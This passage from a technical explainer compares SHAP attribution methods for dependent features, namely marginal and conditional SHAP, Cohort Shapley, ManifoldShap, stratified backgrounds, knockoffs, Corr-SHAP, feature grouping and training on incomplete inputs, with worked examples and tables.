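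The result is a good warning against using SHAP to discover what drives an outcome. But it doesn't measure extrapolation error, because it compares SHAP's description of the fitted model with the true coefficients of the data. If a forest splits on a correlated feature instead of the true cause, even an accurate explanation of that forest will differ from the true ranking.

The difference is clearest for the linear regression. The true relationship is linear, so if the regression estimates the coefficients well, its predictions are also right for every hybrid, however unusual, and any remaining disagreement must have another source. For example, SHAP's overall ranking depends on how widely a feature varies as well as on its coefficient. In the formula $2X_1+X_2$, SHAP ranks $X_2$ above $X_1$ if the values of $X_2$ are spread three times as widely, even though its coefficient is smaller. The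 close agreement in the independent data suggests that the features had similar spreads there, but their spreads may have differed in the correlated data.

A direct test would explain the true formula instead of a fitted model. If the features have equal spreads, marginal SHAP would rank them correctly however correlated they are, because each attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Conditional SHAP could rank them less accurately. In the example with $f=10X_1$, it gives 4 out of 10 to a feature with a coefficient of zero.

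Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional SHAP largely impractical for routine use and suggest grouping related features and reporting one result per group. Computation is an obstacle with 50 features, which form about $10^{15}$ coalitions, so any method would have to sample them. For tables with around eight features, however, TabPFN takes only minutes.

### What a gap between the two methods shows

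The two versions of SHAP can disagree even when the model extrapolates perfectly, so comparing them is not a reliable test for extrapolation. In the example with $f=10X_1$, the attributions for $X_2$ differ by 4, although the model is the same straight line everywhere.

Zhao and colleagues' analysis of the errors helps explain why. For one coalition, let $q$ be the share of hybrids that are off-data, $m_{\text{off}}$ the average prediction for them, and $m_{\text{in}}$ the average prediction for the other hybrids. Then

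$$v_{\text{marg}}-v_{\text{cond}}=q\,(m_{\text{off}}-v_{\text{cond}})+(1-q)(m_{\text{in}}-v_{\text{cond}})$$

Only the first term involves off-data predictions. The second can be large even if every hybrid is realistic, because marginal averaging gives some possible combinations too much weight. For example, if we fix only a patient's age at 34, marginal averaging fills in high blood pressure as often as it occurs in the whole population, although it is less common at that age.

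The spline example shows how little the size of the gap reveals. For the row $X_1=-3$, $X_2=0$, all three models from that example have the same conditional attributions, because they agree on every possible row. Knowing $X_1$ determines the prediction of −3, and knowing only that $X_2=0$ gives an average of −0.80. The conditional attribution of $X_2$ is therefore

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(-0.80-3.19)+\tfrac12(-3+3)\approx-1.99$$

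| Model | Marginal attribution of $X_2$ | Conditional attribution of $X_2$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | +4.40 | −1.99 | 6.4 |
| Tree that splits first on $X_2$ | −2.55 | −1.99 | −0.6 |
| Tree that never splits on $X_2$ | 0 | −1.99 | 2.0 |

The formula has the largest gap and the most extreme off-data predictions. But the tree that never splits on $X_2$ has a gap of 2.0, even though it gives every hybrid the same prediction as a real row with the same $X_1$. The other tree has a smaller gap, although its marginal attribution does depend on its predictions for impossible rows.

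With real data, errors in the conditional estimate can also cause part of the gap, as in the row (5, 1). A gap therefore means that the features' dependence affects the explanation or that the estimate is poor, but the gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

Comparing two models, as in the refitting check, is more informative. If they agree on all possible rows but have different marginal attributions, the difference must come from impossible rows. Real models never agree perfectly, so it helps to calculate conditional attributions for both with the same estimator. If those are nearly the same while the marginal ones differ widely, the likely cause is the models' predictions for unrealistic rows.

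## Restricting SHAP to observed or nearby rows

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible rows, but for every coalition it needs an estimate of how the absent features vary. Other methods try to avoid such rows with less estimation, either by averaging only over real rows or by discarding or replacing unrealistic hybrids. Two other options keep the same sampling but change which features share the credit or how developers train the model.

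### Cohort Shapley

Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues propose, never runs the model on an artificial row. For each coalition $S$, it finds the real rows that resemble the explained row on every feature in $S$. These rows form the cohort $C(S)$, and the value of the coalition is the average of the model's predictions for them:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i\in C(S)}f(x_i)$$

If the coalition contains only patient A's systolic pressure of 102, the cohort is every real patient with a systolic pressure near 102. Each keeps their own age and diastolic pressure, so nobody has an impossible blood pressure. The empty coalition's cohort is the whole table. The explained row belongs to every cohort, so there is always at least one prediction to average.

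We can apply the method to the table of three yes/no features in which every combination occurs once except (1, 1, 0). The model is $x_1-2x_2$, which ignores the third feature, and we explain its prediction for the row (0, 0, 0).

| Features that must match | Real rows in the cohort | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | All seven | −3/7 |
| 1 | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (0,1,1) | −1 |
| 2 | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,0,0), (1,0,1) | 1/2 |
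| 3 | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) | −1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | (0,0,0), (0,0,1) | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (0,0,0), (0,1,0) | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | (0,0,0), (1,0,0) | 1/2 |
| All three | (0,0,0) | 0 |

The Shapley formula turns these averages into attributions of −0.55, +0.95 and +0.03. The third feature gets a small attribution because the missing combination makes rows with $x_3=0$ slightly different from the average row. If all eight combinations occurred equally often, its attribution would be zero.

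For the model that returns 1 for the missing combination and 0 for everything else, Cohort Shapley gives every feature an attribution of zero in every row, because the model predicts 0 for every observed row. The earlier calculation with a single baseline gave attributions of 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3 for the same model.

The difficult part is deciding which rows count as similar. The analyst can set a tolerance for each feature, as in the realism check, or divide a numerical feature into bins and treat values in the same bin as similar. Mase and colleagues cite statistical work on related problems where using more than about three, five or ten bins brought little gain.

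An extreme tolerance makes the method useless. If the tolerance is so small that each row is similar only to itself, the first feature to join a coalition moves the coalition's value from the overall average to $f(x)$, and later features change nothing. Each of the $d$ features is equally likely to come first, so they all get the same attribution, whether or not the model uses them. If the tolerance is so large that all rows are similar, every attribution is zero.

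Ordinary rules can distort the results too. Suppose a model returns the value of one feature, which is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the bins are 20 wide. A row with the value 79 is in a bin that averages 70, and a row with the value 81 is in a bin that averages 90. Their attributions are +20 and +40, although their predictions differ by only 2. Accepting values within 10 of the explained row's value fixes this case and gives +29 and +31. But a row with the value 100 then gets +45 instead of +50, because all its neighbours have lower values. The attributions add up to the final cohort's average prediction minus the overall average, which may differ from $f(x)-E[f(X)]$.

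Mase and colleagues accept that binning can seem arbitrary, but they prefer it to estimating the conditional distribution with a second black box, because anyone can inspect the binning rule.

Cohort Shapley needs only a table of predictions, so it works without access to the model. Mase and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. COMPAS's model is secret, so outsiders can't run it on hybrid rows. The data covered 5,278 Black and White defendants in one Florida county, with age divided into three groups and prior arrests into five.

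COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, but race had a positive attribution for every Black defendant's prediction and a negative one for every White defendant's. Race was therefore associated with the predictions even among defendants who were alike on some of the other recorded features. The attributions don't show why, especially as COMPAS used more features than the table contained. Closely related features also share credit, so a protected feature such as race can look less important than it is.

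### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues keep marginal SHAP's hybrids but discard those that fall where real data are too sparse. If $Z$ is the region with enough data, the value function of their method, ManifoldShap, is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]$$

In practice, one builds the usual hybrids for each coalition, removes those outside $Z$, and averages the predictions for the rest. The explained row itself must lie in $Z$, so the method can't explain the most unusual rows. The attributions add up to the gap between the row's prediction and the average prediction within $Z$.

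$Z$ can be defined as the set of points where the estimated density of the data exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Density values differ so much between datasets that no fixed threshold would suit them all. Taufiq and colleagues therefore choose a share of real rows to leave outside $Z$, such as 1%, and set $\varepsilon$ at the matching percentile of the densities of held-out rows.

A density is hard to estimate when there are many features. With kernel density estimation, a standard method, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ rows and $d$ features. Halving this error takes about 2.8 times as much data with two features and about 19 times as much with 13 features. Taufiq and colleagues suggest using a variational autoencoder for larger tables.

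ManifoldShap only requires the density estimate to place each hybrid on the correct side of the threshold. In a test with 50 features, it picked the right top feature for 78% to 80% of rows using three density estimates of very different quality, compared with 81% using the true density.

Another test measured how much the method attributes to a feature, $X_2$, that the model ignores. The model returned $X_1$, both features were normally distributed, and $Z$ left out 1% of the data. As the correlation between the features rose, the attributions of $X_2$ moved away from zero, though more slowly than under conditional SHAP. At a correlation of 0.99, the two methods gave similar results.

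The table shows the attribution of $X_2$ for the row (1, 1). We use the model $10X_1$ so that the numbers match the earlier example.

| Correlation | Marginal SHAP | ManifoldShap | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.8, fixing $X_2=1$ leaves values of $X_1$ between about −0.9 and 2.5 inside $Z$, a range so wide that the average of $X_1$ rises only from 0 to 0.3. With a correlation of 0.99, the range shrinks to between 0.6 and 1.4, so fixing $X_2$ nearly fixes $X_1$ as well. At this higher correlation, the method also discards about 80% of the hybrids, which leaves about 20 to average if there are 100 background rows.

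ManifoldShap is most useful when two models agree on the data but not elsewhere. Taufiq and colleagues compared a model that returns $X_1$ with one that also adds $5X_2$ outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The two features had a correlation of 0.85. Marginal SHAP gave $X_2$ the larger attribution in none of the rows for the first model and in more than half for the second. ManifoldShap did so in 4% and about 10% of rows, respectively. In theory, changing the model outside $Z$ cannot affect ManifoldShap, so the increase presumably comes from estimation or sampling error.

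With a threshold of zero, the method is the same as marginal SHAP. Raising the threshold removes more doubtful predictions but gives more credit to features the model does not use. In one test with a wavy relationship between the features, leaving out 20% of the data was enough to shift the unused feature's attributions away from zero.

### Stratified backgrounds

Rozenfeld proposes an even simpler change: take the background rows from the same group, or stratum, as the explained row. To explain the prediction for a 20-year-old driver, we use only other 20-year-olds as background data. The rest of the calculation is ordinary marginal SHAP, so existing software can do it.

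The drawback is that SHAP then measures each prediction against the average for its stratum instead of the overall average. Suppose a model predicts 0.20 insurance claims a year for a 20-year-old, and its average prediction is 0.17 for 20-year-olds and 0.10 for all drivers. With the stratified background, SHAP explains only the 0.03 difference from the average for 20-year-olds. Age gets no attribution because everyone in the comparison is the same age.

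To explain the full gap of 0.10, we have to assign the other 0.07 to some feature. Predictions for young drivers are higher partly because of their age and partly because of features correlated with it, such as a short insurance history. We can't tell from the predictions alone how to divide the 0.07, so Rozenfeld uses causal knowledge and assigns all of it to age if age causes the differences in the other features.

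The attributions depend on this assumption. For the spline row $X_1=-3$, $X_2=0$, the attribution of $X_2$ is 0 if we assume that $X_1$ determines $X_2$, and −3.99 if we assume that $X_2$ determines the sign of $X_1$. The causal direction is obvious for age and insurance history, but it would be much less obvious for a pair like income and debt.

Rozenfeld tested the method on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies. The two most strongly dependent features in the model were the driver's age and the bonus-malus score, which insurers lower for drivers without claims and raise for drivers with them. The score runs from 50 to 230, with 100 as the reference level. Most drivers over 35 have scores near 50, while those aged 18 to 23 tend to have scores near 100 because they have had little time to move away from it. Marginal SHAP therefore creates many 20-year-olds with a score of 50, a combination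 that is rare in the data.

The model used boosted trees to predict the logarithm of claim frequency. Rozenfeld explained 3,150 predictions, 50 for each age from 18 to 80, once with an ordinary background and once with a background of drivers of the same age. The two methods gave similar attributions for most features but very different ones for the bonus-malus score. With the same-age background, the score's attributions were higher for older drivers and lower for younger ones.

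The average predictions for drivers over 27 were close to the overall average, but those for younger drivers were far from it. When Rozenfeld assigned these differences to age, the attributions for age changed too. The standard method attributed a lower prediction to being between 30 and 40, but the stratified method did not.

At any given bonus-malus score, the stratified method gave the score a higher attribution for older drivers. Rozenfeld takes this as a sign of a strong interaction between age and score, but the same pattern would appear without one. Suppose the model added 0.01 for each bonus-malus point at every age. Because the method compares each driver with their peers, a score of 100 would get +0.45 for an older driver whose peers average 55, but only +0.05 for a younger driver whose peers average 95.

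The study also has no known correct attributions, so it can't show that the stratified ones are more accurate. Stratifying by age avoids mixing ages, but the background rows can still differ from the explained row on other features in ways that produce unrealistic inputs. Forming strata from several features would help, though in a small table it would soon leave too few rows in each stratum.

### Knockoffs

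Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, fill in absent features with knockoffs, artificial values that preserve the dependence between features. The software generates a complete knockoff row $\tilde X$ for each real row. If the knockoffs are valid, swapping any set of columns between the real and knockoff tables leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so a row that combines values from a real row and its knockoff has the same distribution as real data.

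The value function is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,\tilde X_{\bar S})\mid X=x\bigr]$$

The same knockoffs work for every coalition, so this method needs only one fitted sampler. For tables that mix numbers and categories, Blesch and colleagues use a sequential sampler, one of several kinds. It predicts each feature from the other features and the knockoffs already drawn, then draws a value around that prediction. As with conditional SHAP, an imperfect sampler can still produce impossible rows.

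However, a knockoff depends on all of the explained row's values, including those that SHAP treats as absent, so it resembles the row too closely. For example, suppose the model is $10X_1$, the two features are normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the explained row is (1, 1). If the knockoff method treats both features alike, even the least similar valid knockoffs average 0.78 on each feature. The average prediction with both features absent is then 7.8 instead of 0, which leaves a gap of only 2.2 to explain instead of 10. With a correlation of 0.99, the gap would be just 0.1.

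All of the 2.2 goes to $X_1$. Unlike conditional SHAP, this method gives zero to features the model ignores, because the knockoffs for the other features don't depend on the coalition.

Blesch and colleagues expect smaller attributions for this reason, and suggest that the attributions might also vary less when SHAP samples only some coalitions. They did not measure how accurate the attributions were, and left a comparison with other conditional methods to future work.

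Borgonovo and colleagues apply the same idea to permutation importance using restricted shuffles, knockoffs, and a method that moves a feature only to the ends of a narrow interval around its value.

### Corr-SHAP

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) changes both the filled-in values and the choice of coalitions. It fits a normal distribution to the table and, by default, replaces the absent features with their expected values given the features that are present. Each coalition then needs one prediction instead of an average over many rows.

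However, the prediction for an average row is not the same as the average prediction. Suppose the model is $X_2^2$ and both features are standardised with a correlation of 0.8. Given $X_1=0$, the expected value of $X_2$ is 0, so Corr-SHAP gives the coalition a value of 0. The correct conditional average is 0.36, the remaining variance of $X_2$. The expected values for yes/no columns are also usually fractions, as in an average row.

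Corr-SHAP also samples fewer coalitions of strongly correlated features, which El Hamdi and colleagues regard as redundant. It multiplies a coalition's chance of selection by $e^{-\lambda\bar\rho}$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average absolute correlation among its features and the analyst chooses $\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$ and $\bar\rho=0.9$, the method would draw a coalition about a sixth as often as an uncorrelated one of the same size, then count each draw about six times as heavily.

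With this correction, the penalty has no effect on the attributions when there are enough samples. It affects only the sampling noise, which it can increase. For example, if 90 draws have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 6, the formula that El Hamdi and colleagues use shows that the 100 draws are only as informative as 50 equally weighted ones. Any difference from Kernel SHAP that remains with enough samples must come from the filled-in values.

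El Hamdi and colleagues tested Corr-SHAP with XGBoost models on two medical datasets and two artificial ones. In one artificial dataset, the outcome depended only on $x_1$, but three other features were nearly identical to it. Corr-SHAP divided the credit among all four, while the other methods gave most of it to one. El Hamdi and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable only if the explanation should describe the data rather than the model.

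El Hamdi and colleagues also report a median ratio of 1.0000 between Corr-SHAP's and Kernel SHAP's attributions on all four datasets, which is surprisingly exact for methods that fill in absent features so differently. The ratio compares only the overall size of the attributions. They did not check the attributions against exact conditional ones, so there is little evidence yet that Corr-SHAP is more accurate than earlier estimators.

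### Attributing to groups of features

We can keep dependent features together instead of finding better values for absent ones. Grouping treats several dependent features as one player in the Shapley calculation, so each coalition takes the whole group's values from either the explained row or the background row.

In the stroke example, we can group the two blood pressures. Only four of the original eight rows remain, with the same invented predictions as before:

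| Kept from A | Predicted stroke risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Age | 8% |
| Both blood pressures | 7% |
| Everything | 1% |

The attributions are

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(8-20)+\tfrac12(1-7)=-9$$

$$\phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac12(7-20)+\tfrac12(1-8)=-10$$

The two attributions add up to the full gap of −19 percentage points, and neither depends on an impossible patient. When treated as separate features, systolic and diastolic pressure had attributions of +0.5 and −9.5, which add up to −9 instead of the group's −10. A group's attribution is therefore not always the sum of its members' separate attributions.

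Grouping also removes the arbitrary results in some of the earlier examples. The two currency columns together get 21, whichever formula the software returned. The pair with attributions of +260 and −250 gets 10.

Grouping features hides how much each one contributes. If systolic and diastolic pressure share a group, a doctor can't tell which matters more. Splitting the group's attribution between them would bring back the rows that mix one patient's systolic pressure with another's diastolic pressure. A feature the model ignores can also appear to matter if it shares a group with one that the model uses.

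Features that depend on each other have to be grouped together, but they may not divide into separate groups. Age and blood pressure are related too, so the row with A's age and B's blood pressure is still rare. If every feature depends strongly on some other feature, the only safe group may be all the features together, and its attribution is just the full gap in predictions.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

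The last approach is to train the model to handle missing features. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made an influential case for this in their research on text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. But if the model never saw incomplete inputs in training, its predictions for them depend largely on other things, such as its random starting weights.

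They give the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a placeholder and compares the model's outputs for the two. But the model never saw the placeholder in training, so the data didn't determine the model's output for the placeholder.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to add a copy of each text in a training batch that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same correct answer as the original. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to missing words. They note that another group independently developed an equivalent method at about the same time.

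For a table, the same approach would replace absent features with a marker for "missing", so SHAP would need no hybrids. Training would have to include coalitions of every size, not just those that keep at most half of the features. A model trained this way to minimise squared error would learn conditional averages, as a surrogate network does, but of the real outcomes rather than another model's predictions. Its attributions would therefore resemble those of conditional SHAP, including by giving credit to features that add nothing when all the others are present.

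Only someone who can train the model can use this approach, and it changes the model that needs explaining, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a model already in use. The 0.7-point drop comes from text models of 2021 and may not apply to a table with a dozen columns.

Newer models reduce the need for special training. TabPFN, which Olsen and Christensen used to explain other models, could also serve as the main model. An analyst could then calculate a value for each coalition without hybrid rows, although the network would have to process the training rows again for each coalition.

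### The methods compared

"Unused features" in the table are features that the model ignores.

| Method | Rows used | Extra model needed | Can unused features get attributions? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | Real rows only | None, but needs a similarity rule | Yes | Results depend on the similarity rule |
| ManifoldShap | Hybrids where data are dense enough | Density estimate or classifier | Yes | Cannot explain rows outside the dense region |
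| Stratified backgrounds | Hybrids of rows from the same stratum | None | Only the feature that defines the strata | Needs a causal assumption to explain the full gap |
| Knockoffs | Explained row mixed with its knockoffs | Knockoff sampler | No | Explains only part of the gap when features are strongly correlated |
| Corr-SHAP | Explained row with expected values filled in | Fitted normal distribution | Yes | Inaccurate for curved relationships and yes/no columns |
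| Feature groups | Hybrids that keep each group together | None | Only as part of a group | No separate attributions within a group |
| Training on incomplete inputs | Explained row with features marked as missing | None, but needs special training | Yes | Changes the model and may lower its accuracy |
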